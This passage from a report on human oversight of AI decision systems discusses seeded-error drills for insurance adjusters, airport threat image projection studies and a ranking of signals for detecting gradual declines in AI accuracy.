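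Such a small drill gives only a rough estimate, however. If staff catch three of 20 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, which would put the number of real errors between about 24 and 280. The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the insurer will underestimate how many real errors its staff miss.

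An adjuster who rejects every output will catch every seeded error, so the insurer should also include outputs it knows to be correct and count how often staff reject them. An adjuster who catches nine out of ten seeded errors but also overrules 40 out of 100 correct decisions relies on the system too little.

To run a drill safely, the insurer could copy old claims with known outcomes and change the sorter's decision on some of them. The software should block payment on these copies, whatever the adjuster decides. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the copies and keep them out of the accounts, the accuracy figures and the data used to retrain the sorter. A hospital could use past cases or simulated patients, because a false recommendation about a real patient might cause harm before anyone withdrew it.

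Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. The insurer should reveal each seeded error soon after the adjuster's decision, so that the adjuster doesn't count it against the system. If the insurer added 20 errors to 1,000 claims without revealing them, a sorter that was right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 93% of the time. Drills take up working time. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff may warn each other about the seeded errors or reject good outputs to protect themselves.

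### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used a kind of seeded error for many years. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener reports the threat, the machine shows that it was fake. If the screener misses it, a message appears.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommend pooling a large amount of data before judging any screener. They also recommend a large, representative set of fake threats, because some are much harder to see than others. An insurer that seeded only obvious mistakes would learn little about the difficult ones.

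In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez analysed four months of screeners' responses to fake threats. Screeners detected fewer threats in longer shifts with many bags, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of the busy shifts. A monthly average would hide this pattern, so an organization should also compare drill results by workload and time of day.

Fake threats might also help screeners stay alert, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped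 people find rare targets afterwards. If an AI system makes few mistakes, an occasional session with many seeded errors might therefore work better than a few seeded errors spread over the year.

Baggage screeners search the images themselves, whereas an adjuster starts from an answer the system has already given. The airport studies also used fake threats to measure detection and did not compare airports that used them with airports that didn't. They show that organizations can plant test cases in everyday work, but provide only indirect evidence that drills would correct staff's trust in an AI system.

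### Ranking the signals

This ranking is for an organization that wants its staff's trust in an AI system to fall as the system's performance slowly declines. The main criterion is whether a signal depends on the correctness of the system's current outputs.

| Rank | Signal | Directness | Delay | Cost | Closest test to a gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcome feedback on random outputs | High: shows whether outputs were right | Until the right answer is known | High: someone must check each output | Sudden drop in chess advice, followed by partial recovery |
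| 2 | Recent accuracy figure | High, but only as an average | Weeks or months to collect enough checks | Low if the organization already checks | None: accuracy was fixed |
| 3 | Seeded errors | High for overreliance, low for the system's reliability | Short for each error, months for a good estimate | Moderate, with a risk of harm if an error escapes | None: airport data on detecting threats |
| 4 | Warning triggered by behaviour | Moderate: depends on a separate estimate of reliability | Short once the organization knows about the decline | Low, apart from estimating reliability | Sudden drop from 90% to 50% |
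| 5 | Confidence scores | Low: the system's own estimate | None | Low | None: accuracy was fixed |
| 6 | Abstention | Low: usually the system's own estimate | None | Low, but staff lose some good advice | None: advice was always sound |

The signals that are fastest and easiest to collect rank lowest because they can become unreliable when the system does. Confidence scores and abstention are still useful for deciding which outputs to check first, as long as the organization regularly compares them with correct answers.

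The same random checks can provide both outcome feedback and accuracy figures. Feedback shows staff what the errors look like, while average accuracy is more likely to reveal a small decline. The organization could then use the latest figure to warn adjusters when a particular kind of claim has become worth checking. No experiment described here tested this combination.

The experiments on outcome feedback, warnings, confidence scores, accuracy figures and abstention all tested people working individually. Organizations routinely use fake threats, but the airport studies measured how well screeners detected them, not whether managers changed staffing or suspended a system. To test a whole organization's response, researchers could safely plant errors in several offices, slowly raising the error rate in some and holding it constant in others. They could record how long each office took to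 notice, whether it checked more, and how much correct work it began to reject.
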